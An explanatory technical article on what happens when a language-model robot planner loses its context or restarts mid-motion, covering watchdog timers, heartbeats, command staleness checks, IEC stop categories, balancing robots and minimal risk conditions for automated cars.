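# When an AI Controller Loses Its State While a Machine Is Moving: Safe Stopping, Handoff and Recovery

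## How a language model drives a machine, and what a restart erases

Many robots now take their instructions from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A person describes a job in ordinary words, the model plans the steps, and other software turns each step into motion. The model often runs on a server far from the robot. It can crash, wait on a slow network, or lose part of the text it works from because the text has grown too long. The software and hardware beneath the model determine whether a moving arm then stops, coasts or carries on. Builders therefore have to decide in advance how the machine will detect the failure, which component will take over, and when the job may resume.

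### Three layers and their speeds

Control usually runs through three layers. The top layer is the *planner*, the language model that chooses the next step of the task, typically every few seconds. One example is Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call a "high-level brain" that plans a job while another model controls the motors. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

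The middle layer is the *policy*, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the pot" into short runs of motion commands. The *joint controller*, a fast conventional loop below the policy, drives the motors. Each command it receives is a *setpoint*, a target such as a position or a speed. The loop compares the setpoint with what the joint is doing and corrects the difference, often 500 to 1,000 times a second.

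*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that large policies compute only a few times a second. Robots still move smoothly because each computation produces a run of future commands, called an *action chunk*, which several of the main systems play out at 25 to 120 commands a second. In *Helix*, a system from the American humanoid maker Figure, the model that interprets language and scenes ran at 7 to 9 Hz (cycles a second) and the policy at 200 Hz. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a bottom layer at 1,000 Hz for balance and contact. That layer is a neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so the fastest control loop is not always conventional software. A planner reached over the internet works more slowly. Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming* has the robot's software prompt the model once a second and caps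 video at one frame a second.

The layers also differ in how much of the past they keep. A joint controller typically holds the current setpoint and a few running figures on recent error. Most policies keep nothing from the past. Kadam and Parsa call them "effectively Markovian", meaning their output depends only on the current images, instruction and joint positions. That is enough to grasp a handle, but not to choose an action that depends on what happened earlier, because different histories can lead to the same view. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) discusses this problem as perceptual aliasing. *Heed* (2026) gives the example of a boiled egg, which looks exactly the same in the pot whether it is soft, medium or hard.

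Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, measured the effect on real robots at the company Physical Intelligence. Their policy without memory had to find an object in one of four drawers and opened the right one 25% of the time. It was right half the time about whether to add another scoop of coffee. Guessing would give the same results. They then gave the policy several seconds of video and had a higher-level model keep a running written summary, along the lines of "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter". With both, the robot managed jobs that need up to fifteen minutes of memory. A robot built this way stores the long history of its job as text, which it can lose.

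### The planner's context and how it shrinks

A model's *context* is the text and images it receives as input when it makes a decision. The only other information it can use is in its weights, the numbers fixed during training. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software agents, treats the context as the agent's working state, meaning its observations, constraints, partial progress and unresolved subgoals. A robot planner's context holds the same things plus camera frames, which take up a lot of room.

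A language model can take in only a limited amount of input. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists a limit of 131,072 tokens (fragments of text or image). The Live API, the streaming service through which ER 2 can run a robot, has a similar limit. Because of it, a session with sound and video ends after two minutes unless the developer turns on some form of compression, according to Google's *Session management with Live API*. Without compression, the session would end before the robot finished a kitchen job of several minutes.

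The crudest way to make room is *truncation*, which cuts the oldest part of the context. According to the technical reference for Google's *Live API*, when the context reaches 80% of the limit, the server by default discards material from the beginning until half of that remains. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the context shrinks from about 102,000 tokens to about 51,000. The server always keeps the system instructions, which the developer sets before the session starts, so a rule such as "do not cross the line while someone is there" survives if the developer included it there. If a cook told the robot the rule in the first minute, it is among the first things discarded, along with the request that started the job.

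*Compaction* replaces older context with a summary. According to *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a language model often writes the summary, and the agent continues from it. This can keep an early rule that truncation would drop, but the summarising model has to guess what will matter later and can also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues show a coding agent that had to remove a function from one file and leave another alone. After compaction, the instruction was to remove it "everywhere", and the agent broke the code. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that an agent compacts its context many times in one session, so a mistake in an early summary can pass into later ones.

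Compaction also takes time. The agent usually pauses while the summary is written, which takes seconds according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026). Some agents compact on a fixed schedule, and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that this often interrupts an active subgoal. The pause only delays a text task, but a robot may be holding a heavy object in the air when it begins.

A *restart* erases the most. The process that runs the model ends, a new one begins, and the context is lost unless something outside the model has stored it. Restarts can be routine. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* describes a limit of about ten minutes per connection, with a warning about 60 seconds before the end. A developer can have the server save the session and issue a token for resuming it, but this is off by default.

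The server issues no resumption token while the model is generating or executing function calls, and Google warns that resuming from such a point "will result in some data loss". Google's robot guide tells developers to make every physical action a function call that blocks until the robot has finished. The session therefore appears to be unresumable for as long as the machine is moving, and the newest usable token dates from before the motion began.

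### An arm carrying a pot

An invented example with illustrative figures shows the physical scale of these losses. An arm is carrying an open pot of hot liquid across a kitchen at 0.5 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², an obstacle is 1 m ahead, and the planner needs 20 s to restart. The planner was about to send the arm around the obstacle when its process stopped.

At constant speed the arm reaches the obstacle in 2 s. Stopping takes 0.25 s and a little over 6 cm (speed squared over twice the braking rate, or 0.25/4 m), so braking has to begin within about 1.9 s. The planner comes back 18 s after the collision. During the full 20 s, a joint controller at 1,000 Hz runs 20,000 cycles, which is ample time for a sensible response if one has been specified in advance.

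Stopping can also cause a spill. Steady braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the liquid by about 11 degrees. In a pot 24 cm wide, that raises the level at the front wall by about 2.4 cm, so a pot filled to 2 cm below the rim spills. A sudden stop makes the liquid slosh higher still. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. The gripper also has to keep gripping throughout the stop.

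The table lists what the planner's context held at that moment and whether the robot could recover each item using vision and touch.

| What the context held | On this arm | Can sensors bring it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The pot goes to the serving counter | No; the same view fits a trip to the sink |
| The step reached | The soup has simmered and has its salt | Rarely |
| What the gripper holds | An open pot, full and hot | Partly; a camera shows a pot and a force sensor its weight, but heat needs a thermometer |
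| Standing rules | "Do not cross the line while someone is there" | No; a camera shows the line and the person, not the rule |
| Commands sent but not finished | The rest of the present movement | Yes, if the lower layers report what they are still executing |

Truncation tends to remove the goal and the spoken rules first, because people state them early. Compaction can drop or reword any row in the table. A restart with no stored session erases every row.

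Video is an unreliable guide to which step a task has reached. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2, given a video feed and asked which fifth of a task it shows, is right 57.4% of the time, which they present as better than competing models. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, draw a related distinction between an attempted grasp and a confirmed one, since a robot's fingers can close without holding the cup. A planner that has lost the record of the confirmation has only the closed fingers as evidence.

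Commands may still be in progress when a controller loses its state. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a remote policy that sends ten joint targets at a time, enough for about a third of a second of motion at the intended 30 Hz. For the pot-carrying arm, that is 17 cm of travel already commanded when the connection fails. An order from the planner, such as "carry the pot to the counter", takes much longer to finish, and a restarted planner with no record of it may repeat or contradict it. When a client interrupts the model and the server cancels a call that has already had effects, Google suggests that the client may try to undo them, which is possible for a calendar entry but not for poured soup.

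### Three forms of failure, as they look from below

The joint controller receives setpoints and has no view of the task. From there, trouble higher up takes one of three forms.

With *missing commands*, the controller above stops sending commands. The arm finishes the rest of its chunk, and what it does next depends on the last setpoint. If that was a position, the arm goes there and holds. If it was a speed, a joint controller with no rule for silence keeps the pot moving at 0.5 m/s until it hits the obstacle. This failure is at least easy to detect with a timer.

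*Stale commands* still arrive, but they are old, late or repeated. Suppose a network fault delays the policy's camera images by one second. Setpoints reach the joints at the usual rate and within the usual limits, but each one suits a position half a metre behind the arm. The robot can't detect this from the setpoint values alone. It would have to track the age of the information behind each command. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that does this by giving its fast half the measured age of the slow half's latest output. Its developers knew of no earlier vision-language-action model that did the same.

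When the planner stalls, it stops sending commands to the policy, but the policy may keep turning current images into new motion based on its last instruction. The joint controller then still receives a normal stream of commands. Only the instruction is out of date, and 20 s is long enough for it to become wrong, for instance because somebody has stepped into the path.

With *lost context*, commands still arrive on time, but the model's context is missing part of the task, its progress or its rules. For example, if truncation has removed the cook's rule about the line, the planner can send the pot across while the cook is standing there, using setpoints that are smooth, recent and within limits. No check on the command alone can catch this because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains, the same command has different consequences depending on the state of the world when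 it arrives.

Asking the planner whether it is still running does little to reveal a lost task. In Google's sample code, the robot's software prompts the planner every second, and the planner has to answer "ack" if the current step is going well or if no task is active. A planner that has lost its task would therefore give the same reply as one that has checked the current step and found nothing wrong.

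A single restart can cause all three forms in turn. First, commands stop arriving. Then, if the network has delayed earlier commands, they arrive in a burst. Finally, the new planner starts sending commands on time but with an empty context.

### What counts as recovery

"Recovery" covers three outcomes, and a machine can achieve one without the others. The most urgent is reaching a *safe state*, in which the risk is acceptable and which the machine can maintain without the failed component. For the arm, this might mean standing still with the pot level, the gripper closed and the motors powered. Reaching this state requires no planner or knowledge of the recipe, but the arm has to start in under two seconds. How long it must hold the pot also matters, because many arms could hold a full one for 20 s but fewer could do so for an hour.

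Restoring the conditions for the task takes longer. Even after the planner is running again, someone or something has to establish whether the pot is in the gripper, how much has spilled, whether the path is clear and which rules apply. Some of the work may also be physical. Gao and colleagues point out that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which the original plan cannot continue, and a hard stop that half empties the pot may well do so.

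Continuing the task means that the arm moves again under a planner that has the goal, the current step and the rules. It is a nuisance if the arm stops safely but never delivers the soup. It is worse if the restarted planner resumes from its last stored record, skips the checks and orders the trip to the counter a second time, and the pot crosses the line in front of the cook before it arrives. That run would still count as a success in a log of completed deliveries.

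## Product documentation: watchdog timers and what they can detect

A machine needs only a clock to detect that the controller above it has stopped communicating. It usually does this with a *watchdog*, a timer that triggers a set reaction unless something resets it in time. Several makers of robot arms and drone software offer one for the link to an outside computer. Their documentation describes the timeouts, so readers can calculate how far a machine would travel before it stopped. It also describes, sometimes only in a warning box, which failures the timer will miss.

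### How a watchdog works

The simplest watchdog is a hardware counter that counts down from a set value, the *timeout*. The software it guards must regularly send a reset signal, which restarts the count. If the software crashes or hangs, the resets stop, the counter reaches zero, and the hardware triggers a reaction without the software's help. Inside a computer chip, the reaction is usually a restart of the processor. Microchip's *WWDT* describes a timer of this type with timeouts from 1 ms to 256 s. On the link to a robot, the reset signal is a *heartbeat*, a regular message that one component sends another to show it is running, and the reaction is usually a stop.

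A crashed program may be stuck in a loop that contains the reset instruction, in which case a simple watchdog never fires. A *windowed* watchdog accepts resets only during part of the timeout period. If the timeout is 100 ms and the window is the second half, a reset after 20 ms counts as a fault, as does no reset within 100 ms. Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, reasons that a crashed program will probably run faster or slower than usual and so miss the window. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, from In Compliance, also describes challenge-response watchdogs, which send the processor a question and wait for the right answer.

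The timer also has to be independent of whatever it watches. Ganssle wants it to have its own clock, because otherwise a failed processor clock would stop the watchdog too, and settings that the software can't change. He recalls a gamma-ray gauge for measuring hot steel whose software crashed. The watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter, but the crashed code was still running and reopened it while an engineering executive had his head in the beam. A robot's stop needs to be independent of its controller too, so that a malfunctioning controller can't cancel it.

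The standard example is Clementine, an American lunar probe. NASA records that on 7 May 1994 a computer problem made a thruster fire until the propellant was gone. The National Academies, whose committee interviewed members of the team, attribute the loss to a software error. According to Ganssle, the designers had set a time limit on thruster firings in software, which froze along with the computer, and had left the processor's built-in hardware watchdog unused. Aerospace Corporation's *lessons from mistakes* also reports that the software limit could not run.

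Both accounts of the watchdog are second-hand. The closest to an official account is NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1997), which describes a mission that ended when thrusters kept firing because the team had lacked the resources to build the independent watchdog it had planned. It doesn't name the spacecraft, but it mentions a software patch that never reached the probe, and the Aerospace Corporation lists the same omission for Clementine.

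The Aerospace Corporation adds that a hard-wired timer later saved the asteroid probe NEAR from a "similar computer crash". That comparison is less well supported, because Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, traced the start of NEAR's trouble to a safety threshold set too low and a command missing from a script. They could not fully explain the thousands of thruster firings that followed.

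### What robot arms and drones do when messages stop

Robot arms from Franka Robotics take a new command from an outside computer every millisecond. The arm stops if 20 commands in a row fail to arrive in time, according to Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting*, a guide for users of its Polymetis control software. Franka Robotics' own *Troubleshooting* describes the same error without giving the count. It also describes a second check that stops the arm if a command differs too much from the one before, which could catch a jump when commands resume after a gap.

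Mecademic, which makes small industrial arms, leaves it to the developer to start the watchdog timer and choose its timeout. Mecademic's *ConnectionWatchdog* describes a command that starts the timer with any timeout from 1 ms to almost 50 days, and the outside program must repeat the command before the timer expires. Without the watchdog, the robot still monitors the network connection while moving, but it may take from a few milliseconds to several seconds to detect a loss. The company recommends the watchdog for frozen programs as well as broken networks. A frozen program can leave its connection open, so monitoring the connection alone may not detect the failure.

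PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, is more demanding about the signal and more flexible about the reaction. While an outside computer is flying the drone, in what PX4 calls Offboard mode, the autopilot has to receive a "proof of life" at 2 Hz, as PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* explains. If the signal stops for longer than a timeout that the user sets, the drone leaves this mode and lands or takes some other action, also chosen in advance. (Which reaction is safe depends on the machine and its load, a question that safety standards take up.)

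The signal PX4 accepts as proof of life depends on how the outside computer is connected. With MAVLink, a common drone protocol, the setpoints themselves are the proof, so the computer has to keep sending them even to hold the drone still. With ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, the proof is a separate heartbeat message. The computer can publish a position once and then send only heartbeats, and PX4 will not trigger its failsafe if setpoints stop. An old setpoint can therefore stay in force indefinitely while the heartbeats continue.

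PX4 also can't distinguish ROS 2 setpoints from its own internal ones. If the outside computer keeps publishing setpoints after the drone has switched to another mode, they can conflict with the autopilot's, with "unexpected, and possibly catastrophic" results. A controller that resumes publishing setpoints after a restart without checking the mode could cause this.

Outside programs can write values over a data link to the controllers of robot arms made by Universal Robots, a Danish company. According to the company's *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide*, "Inputs retain their last received value". This is sensible for a setting such as the state of a lamp. But if the robot's own program reads its speed from one of these inputs, it will keep reading the last value, such as 0.5 m/s, after the sender fails, unless the developer has added a timeout.

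Whether a timeout applies can also depend on the kind of setpoint. A user of ArduPilot, another drone autopilot, reported in *SET_POSITION_TARGET_LOCAL_NED does not "time out" when sending velocity* that the drone stopped in mid-air when velocity commands ceased. The user understood the timeout to be three seconds. Position commands had no such timeout, which makes some sense because only a position gives the drone somewhere to stop.

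### How long the timeout can be

An arm keeps moving at its current speed *v* until the timer fires after time *t*, and then brakes at rate *a*. It travels *v·t* during the wait and *v²/(2a)* while braking, so the total is

distance = *v·t* + *v²/(2a)*

For the arm with the pot, braking always takes 0.0625 m, and the rest depends on the timeout.

| Timeout | Comparable figure | Distance to standstill | Left of the 1 m |
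|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | Franka's 20 missed commands | 0.07 m | 0.93 m |
| 0.5 s | The gap between two heartbeats at 2 Hz | 0.31 m | 0.69 m |
| 1 s | Two such gaps | 0.56 m | 0.44 m |
| 3 s | The ArduPilot user's limit for velocity commands | 1.56 m | None; the arm hits the obstacle |

At 0.5 m/s, the arm has to start braking within about 1.9 s, which is also the longest usable timeout. At 1 m/s, the braking distance is four times as long, and with a 1 s timeout the arm travels 1.25 m in total, which is too far. The formula leaves out any delay between the timer firing and the brakes taking hold.

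A queue of commands also adds to the stopping distance, because the timer starts only when the queue is empty. If the policy fails just after delivering a third of a second of motion, the software that plays out the chunk will keep sending commands to the joints at the normal rate. With a 20 ms timeout, the arm then stops after about 0.24 m instead of 0.07 m.

A shorter timeout reduces the distance the arm travels before stopping, but it also risks more false stops. Each false stop interrupts the job, and braking this arm may spill soup. Franka's tolerance of 20 missed commands allows for ordinary delays. Facebook Research gives a sample measurement in which one of its control loops took 0.22 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst. The worst case would miss about four commands, well short of 20. Even so, Franka Robotics tells users to connect the computer directly to the robot's control unit,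 without a network switch, and to turn off the processor's power-saving features, because switches and power saving can introduce delays.

The user report *ftRtdeInputEnable() causes immediate PROTECTIVE_STOP (C207A0) in URSim* shows how a routine restart can trip a short timer. The user was simulating a Universal Robots arm and wanted to feed it made-up force readings from a second simulator, to see how the arm would behave when it pressed against a wall. A single library call was supposed to switch the force input on, but every time, the simulated arm went into a protective stop 103 ms after the call.

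The user traced the cause to the library. To switch on the force input, the library stopped the program running on the robot, uploaded a changed version and started that, which took about 100 ms. During this gap, the library detected no running program and wrote no force data, so the force input's own watchdog, which had a 100 ms timeout, fired.

None of the user's fixes worked. Starting the data feed before the call did not help, because the data could not get through during the restart. A longer timeout set through the library applied to a different watchdog. Pausing for 200 or 500 ms after the call had no effect. The user also tried to set a more tolerant watchdog for the force input from within the robot's program, but the restart erased that setting along with the program.

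This is one user's diagnosis, made on a simulator. If it is right, the watchdog worked correctly, since a timer can't distinguish a planned restart from a broken cable. The user asked how to set a timeout of 2 s with the reaction "ignore". That would do no harm in a simulator, but on the arm with the pot, 2 s would be too long even if the timeout triggered a proper stop.

No timeout works well for the planner. Its decisions are seconds apart, so a timer short enough to prevent the collision would fire during normal operation, and any timeout under 1.9 s would expire before a 20 s restart finished. A timer can still detect that the planner has stopped working, but it can't be relied on to keep the pot away from the obstacle. Limiting how far each command can move the arm partly solves this. If the planner sends the arm to a position 0.8 m ahead instead of commanding "forward at 0.5 m/s", the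 arm will stop there whether or not another command arrives.

### Where the heartbeat should come from

In the most instructive failure among these products, the watchdog kept receiving its signal. *Offboard mode is not dropped*, a user's report, describes a drone whose onboard computer sent target positions to PX4 about 20 times a second through MAVSDK, a software library for controlling drones. During a flight, another application in the chain crashed and the new targets stopped. The user had configured a timeout and expected the drone to return to its launch point, but it kept flying straight ahead.

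With debugging output turned on, the user saw that the library was still sending messages after the application had stopped supplying targets. The source code shows that version 2.4.1 of the library sent the last stored target every 0.05 s, whether or not it had received a new one. PX4 needed two signals a second and was getting twenty, all valid in form, so it did not trigger the failsafe.

The report comes from a single user, but other sources support the explanation. MAVSDK's *Offboard Control* states that the vehicle follows the last setpoint the program called, and that the library automatically stops sending setpoints if the vehicle leaves Offboard mode. Another user, in *Offboard*, called the library 100 times a second and found that yaw setpoints still reached the drone every 50 ms, so the library was setting the rate. Resending maintains the steady stream that PX4 requires, even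 when an application is slow or holds one setpoint for a while. But it also means the heartbeat no longer shows whether the program is healthy.

Ganssle describes the same problem inside a single computer running several tasks, most of which may have crashed: "Perhaps only one is still alive - no doubt that which kicks the dog." A developer can easily create this problem in a robot by sending the heartbeat from a separate thread, which keeps it regular but also keeps it going after the main program hangs. This is particularly tempting when controlling PX4 through ROS 2, because the heartbeat is already a separate message.

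A heartbeat should therefore originate in the component whose failure must stop the machine, ideally in the same routine that computes the commands. Any component between that routine and the watchdog should pass the heartbeat on, not generate its own. A library may still need to cover a brief gap in commands. In *Offboard mode*, an earlier user who asked about MAVSDK's behaviour thought it acceptable to repeat a setpoint for "a very limited period" before another flight mode took over. The arm with the pot would move 10 cm during 0.2 s of repetition.

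The layers run at such different speeds that one heartbeat can't monitor the whole robot. The joint controller can monitor the policy with a timeout of tens of milliseconds, while a separate timer of several seconds monitors the planner. If the policy's heartbeat is used in place of the planner's, the joint controller will receive a healthy signal even while the arm follows a command from a planner that stopped ten seconds ago.

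### Checking the age of a command and the progress of the task

A plain watchdog timer measures the time since the last message arrived, so it detects only missing messages. The usual additions check the message's contents.

A *sequence number* is a counter that the sender raises by one with each new command. An unchanged number means the command is a repeat, a skipped number means a command was lost, and a lower number means an old command arrived after a newer one or the sender restarted. In the drone case, this would have exposed the resent target if the application had assigned the number, but not if the library had numbered each message as it sent it, because every repeat would then have had a new number.

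A *timestamp* can show how old a command's data is if it records when the data was captured. In the earlier example of the delayed camera images, a timestamp applied on sending would make the command appear only a few milliseconds old. The image's capture time therefore has to be passed along with the data through every layer. The robot can then refuse any command based on an image older than, say, 0.2 s, by which time the arm has moved 10 cm. PX4's ROS 2 heartbeat contains a timestamp, but the failsafe depends on whether the messages keep arriving. The timestamp also applies only to the heartbeat, so it can be recent even when the setpoint is old.

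Comparing times on two computers requires their clocks to agree. The robot can avoid this problem by sending out its own time and having the AI controller return it with each command. Universal Robots provides the parts for this. The arm's own controller reports the seconds since it started, outside programs can write numbers into spare registers, and in recent versions the program on the robot can read both. A developer would still have to write the comparison and make sure that the AI controller returns the time that belongs to the image it used.

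Even a recent command may come from a planner that has stopped making progress. For ordinary software, Ganssle advises resetting the watchdog only after the program has done several unrelated things correctly. In his example, each stage of the program adds a fixed amount to a variable, and the watchdog is reset only if the total is correct at every check, so skipping a stage prevents the reset. A robot could apply the same idea by sending the planner's heartbeat only if a new image has arrived, the model has produced a valid decision from it, and the arm has moved roughly as commanded. This would detect a planner whose process is running but whose model has stalled.

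| Failure | Timer alone | With sequence number and image time | With progress check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing commands | Detects it | Also shows how many messages went missing | Detects it, usually later |
| Stale commands | Misses it while messages arrive | Detects repeats and old data | Detects it once the motion goes wrong |
| Lost context | Misses it | Misses it | May detect a lost goal or step; misses a lost rule |

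Watchdogs mostly cannot detect lost context. If the planner has lost the pot's destination, a progress check can detect the problem when the arm wanders or stops short. But if the planner has lost only the cook's rule about the line, the check will show excellent progress, since breaking the rule gets the pot to the counter sooner. A challenge-response check could detect this by querying the planner for the rules that apply and comparing the answer with a separate record, provided someone had already written the rule into that record.

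## Safety standards: which state counts as safe

A watchdog can trigger a reaction within milliseconds, but the builder must choose that reaction in advance. For factory machines it is usually some kind of stop, and the standards classify stops by what happens to the motors' power. This matters little for a conveyor belt, but much more for an arm holding something up or a machine that can't stay upright without its motors.

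### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories*. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's arms. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake in a controlled way and removes power once the machine is still. A category 2 stop brakes in the same way but leaves the power on.

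Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, since no software has to plan how to slow the arm. But without motor power the joints would keep turning by inertia, so mechanical brakes have to engage at the same time and stop them by friction, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm can leave its programmed path as a result. An arm that was moving around a shelf could swing into it. These stops also wear out the brakes, and Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* tells users to avoid them unless there is no alternative. Machines without such brakes coast to a halt, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells users to keep people out of the area until the machine has stopped.

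In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its programmed path while it slows down, but it needs working motors, a working joint controller and power until it stops. After a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm in place. Rainbow's arms then enter a "safe operating stop", in which the safety system checks that the joints stay still. The robot can continue without the restart it would need after a category 0 or 1 stop.

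The motor holds a raised joint against gravity while it has power, and the brake has to hold it afterwards. Springs typically close a robot's brakes and electricity holds them open, so the brakes can hold an unpowered arm indefinitely. But they take a moment to close, and a loaded arm can sag in the meantime.

The gripper needs separate attention because it often comes from another maker and has its own supply of electricity or air. An electric gripper with a self-locking screw keeps its grip when it loses power. A suction cup lets go once the pump stops, unless a valve traps the vacuum. A builder therefore can't tell from the category number whether the load will stay up.

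| Stop category | Raised joint | Gripper and load |
|---|---|---|
| 0: power off at once | The brakes have to catch it, and it may sag | A hard jolt; the load stays only if the gripper holds without power |
| 1: brake, then power off | The motors hold it during braking, the brakes afterwards | A smoother stop; afterwards the load depends on the unpowered gripper |
| 2: brake, power stays on | The motors hold it throughout | A smoother stop; the gripper can stay powered |

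### Stopping the pot

When a pot slows down at a steady rate *a*, the surface of the liquid tilts by arctan(*a/g*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² tilts it by 11 degrees, which is already enough to spill the soup. If the arm's mechanical brakes slow it at 10 m/s² in a category 0 stop, it stops in 0.05 s and little more than 1 cm, and the formula gives about 45 degrees. The soup would slosh violently and spill, but it would not settle at that angle, because the stop is much shorter than the roughly half a second a wave takes to swing across a pot this size and back.

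Categories 1 and 2 leave the braking rate to the builder. At 0.5 m/s², the arm takes 1 s and 25 cm to stop, and the soup's surface tilts by about 3 degrees. The soup rises 0.6 cm at the front wall, so it stays in the pot even if sloshing doubles the rise. But the arm has to start braking within 1.5 s instead of 1.9 s to stay clear of the obstacle 1 m ahead, so a gentler stop requires earlier detection. If a person steps in front of the arm, it may have to brake much harder, even if the soup spills. The arm therefore needs at least two kinds of stop, one for when the planner goes silent and one for when a person is in the way.

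Opening the gripper is worse than any of these stops. If dropped from 90 cm, the pot would hit the floor at about 4 m/s with all of its hot contents. Software that responds to a fault by switching off every output could open the gripper, depending on how the gripper works.

If only the planner has failed, the motors and the joint controller still work, so category 2 suits the pot well, and the job can continue after 20 s. However, *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, states that category 2 may not be used for a shutdown in the event of danger. That rule makes sense where someone is about to reach into a machine, because a powered motor can move again. But Universal Robots and Rainbow both offer category 2 as a safe stop alongside the other two categories, so practice is broader than wenglor's rule suggests. The safety system should still cut the power if the arm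 moves when it should be stationary. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

An arm bolted to the floor can become safe almost anywhere along its path, but other machines need power and at least one working controller to reach their safe state.

| Machine | Usual safe state | If all power goes at once |
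|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Standing still with the load gripped | The brakes hold the arm; the load depends on the gripper |
| Wheeled vehicle | Parked out of traffic with the brake on | It may roll, or block a lane |
| Drone | On the ground | It falls |
| Walking robot | Sitting, kneeling or resting against a support | It falls, possibly onto someone |
| Robot supporting a person | The person resting on a bed, chair or floor | The support gives way, or locks and leaves the person suspended |

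A drone can hover safely without its outside computer only until its battery runs low. A robot lifting a patient can also pause, but a person can't hang in a sling for an hour. For such machines a stop is temporary, and the builder has to specify what follows it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several options, including a controlled retreat, moving to a stable support, working with less force and safely unloading whatever the robot is carrying.

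A two-legged robot has the least room for error. Its weight sits high above two small feet, so even when it appears to stand still, a balance controller must continuously correct slight leans before they grow, by pushing with the ankles and hips or by taking a step. Without power, the knees and hips fold under the robot's weight. Brakes on every joint would hold its pose, but it would still topple if its centre of mass had moved past the edge of its feet, which is quite likely if the power fails in mid-stride. An emergency stop that protects people from a fixed arm could therefore make a heavy humanoid fall on them.

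According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, circulated by the British trade association MTA, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and those for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around. The new standard is to cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

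ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. In June 2026 it was at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun its consultation on a first full draft. A wider vote and formal approval normally follow before publication. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid carrying soup in a family kitchen. It also leaves out the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid.

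Other standards work is at a similar stage. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) describes a group of more than 60 people that called for measures of stability and tests of how humanoids respond to a fall. Its leader, Aaron Prather, expected finished standards in 18 to 36 months, between early 2027 and late 2028. Until then, builders of balancing robots have to work out their own safe states.

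### The minimal risk condition of automated cars

In car standards, the *minimal risk condition* is the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The definition allows for different places to stop. A car stopped on a hard shoulder and one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway may both be stable until another vehicle arrives.

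A car may also be able to finish its trip after a fault. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes faults after which a car could do so using its redundant parts, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain roads. For more serious faults, ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), the first part of a standard on manoeuvres that bring a car to a halt, covers stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane.

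SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the levels of driving automation, requires a human to be ready to take over at level 3. At level 4, it expects the automated system to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, but it lets that condition vary with the type and extent of the system's own failure. In an essay for Stanford CIS (2022), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the condition needs a lower bound. If it is whatever the damaged system can still achieve, Smith reasons, then the system always reaches it. Any car that reliably comes to a halt somewhere would count as level 4, and level 3 would cease to exist.

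Smith splits the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that the system can do in its present state. The *expected* condition is what a fully working system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best that the system can still do, but a working system would have reached the shoulder. The automated system has then failed, even if it responded to the damage as well as it could. At a minimum, Smith requires the car to stop outside an active traffic lane unless the surroundings or parts of the vehicle outside the automated system prevent it.

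One weakness of the proposal, which Smith acknowledges, is that it requires a boundary between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle, and parts such as the brake actuators could belong to either. J3016 is flexible because no single stopping place suits every breakdown. The lower bound still allows for vehicle breakdowns and only prevents a manufacturer from using the automated system's own limits as an excuse. If a designer leaves out a backup power supply, for example, a power failure does not lower the standard the car has to meet.

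Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points to robotaxis that stalled in traffic lanes and says level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that pauses where a human driver would not. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a car whose human fallback doesn't respond must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term than "minimal". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that SAE, the body behind J3016, objected in April that the draft did not define an unsafe place to stop and would not require manufacturers to report stopping in one.

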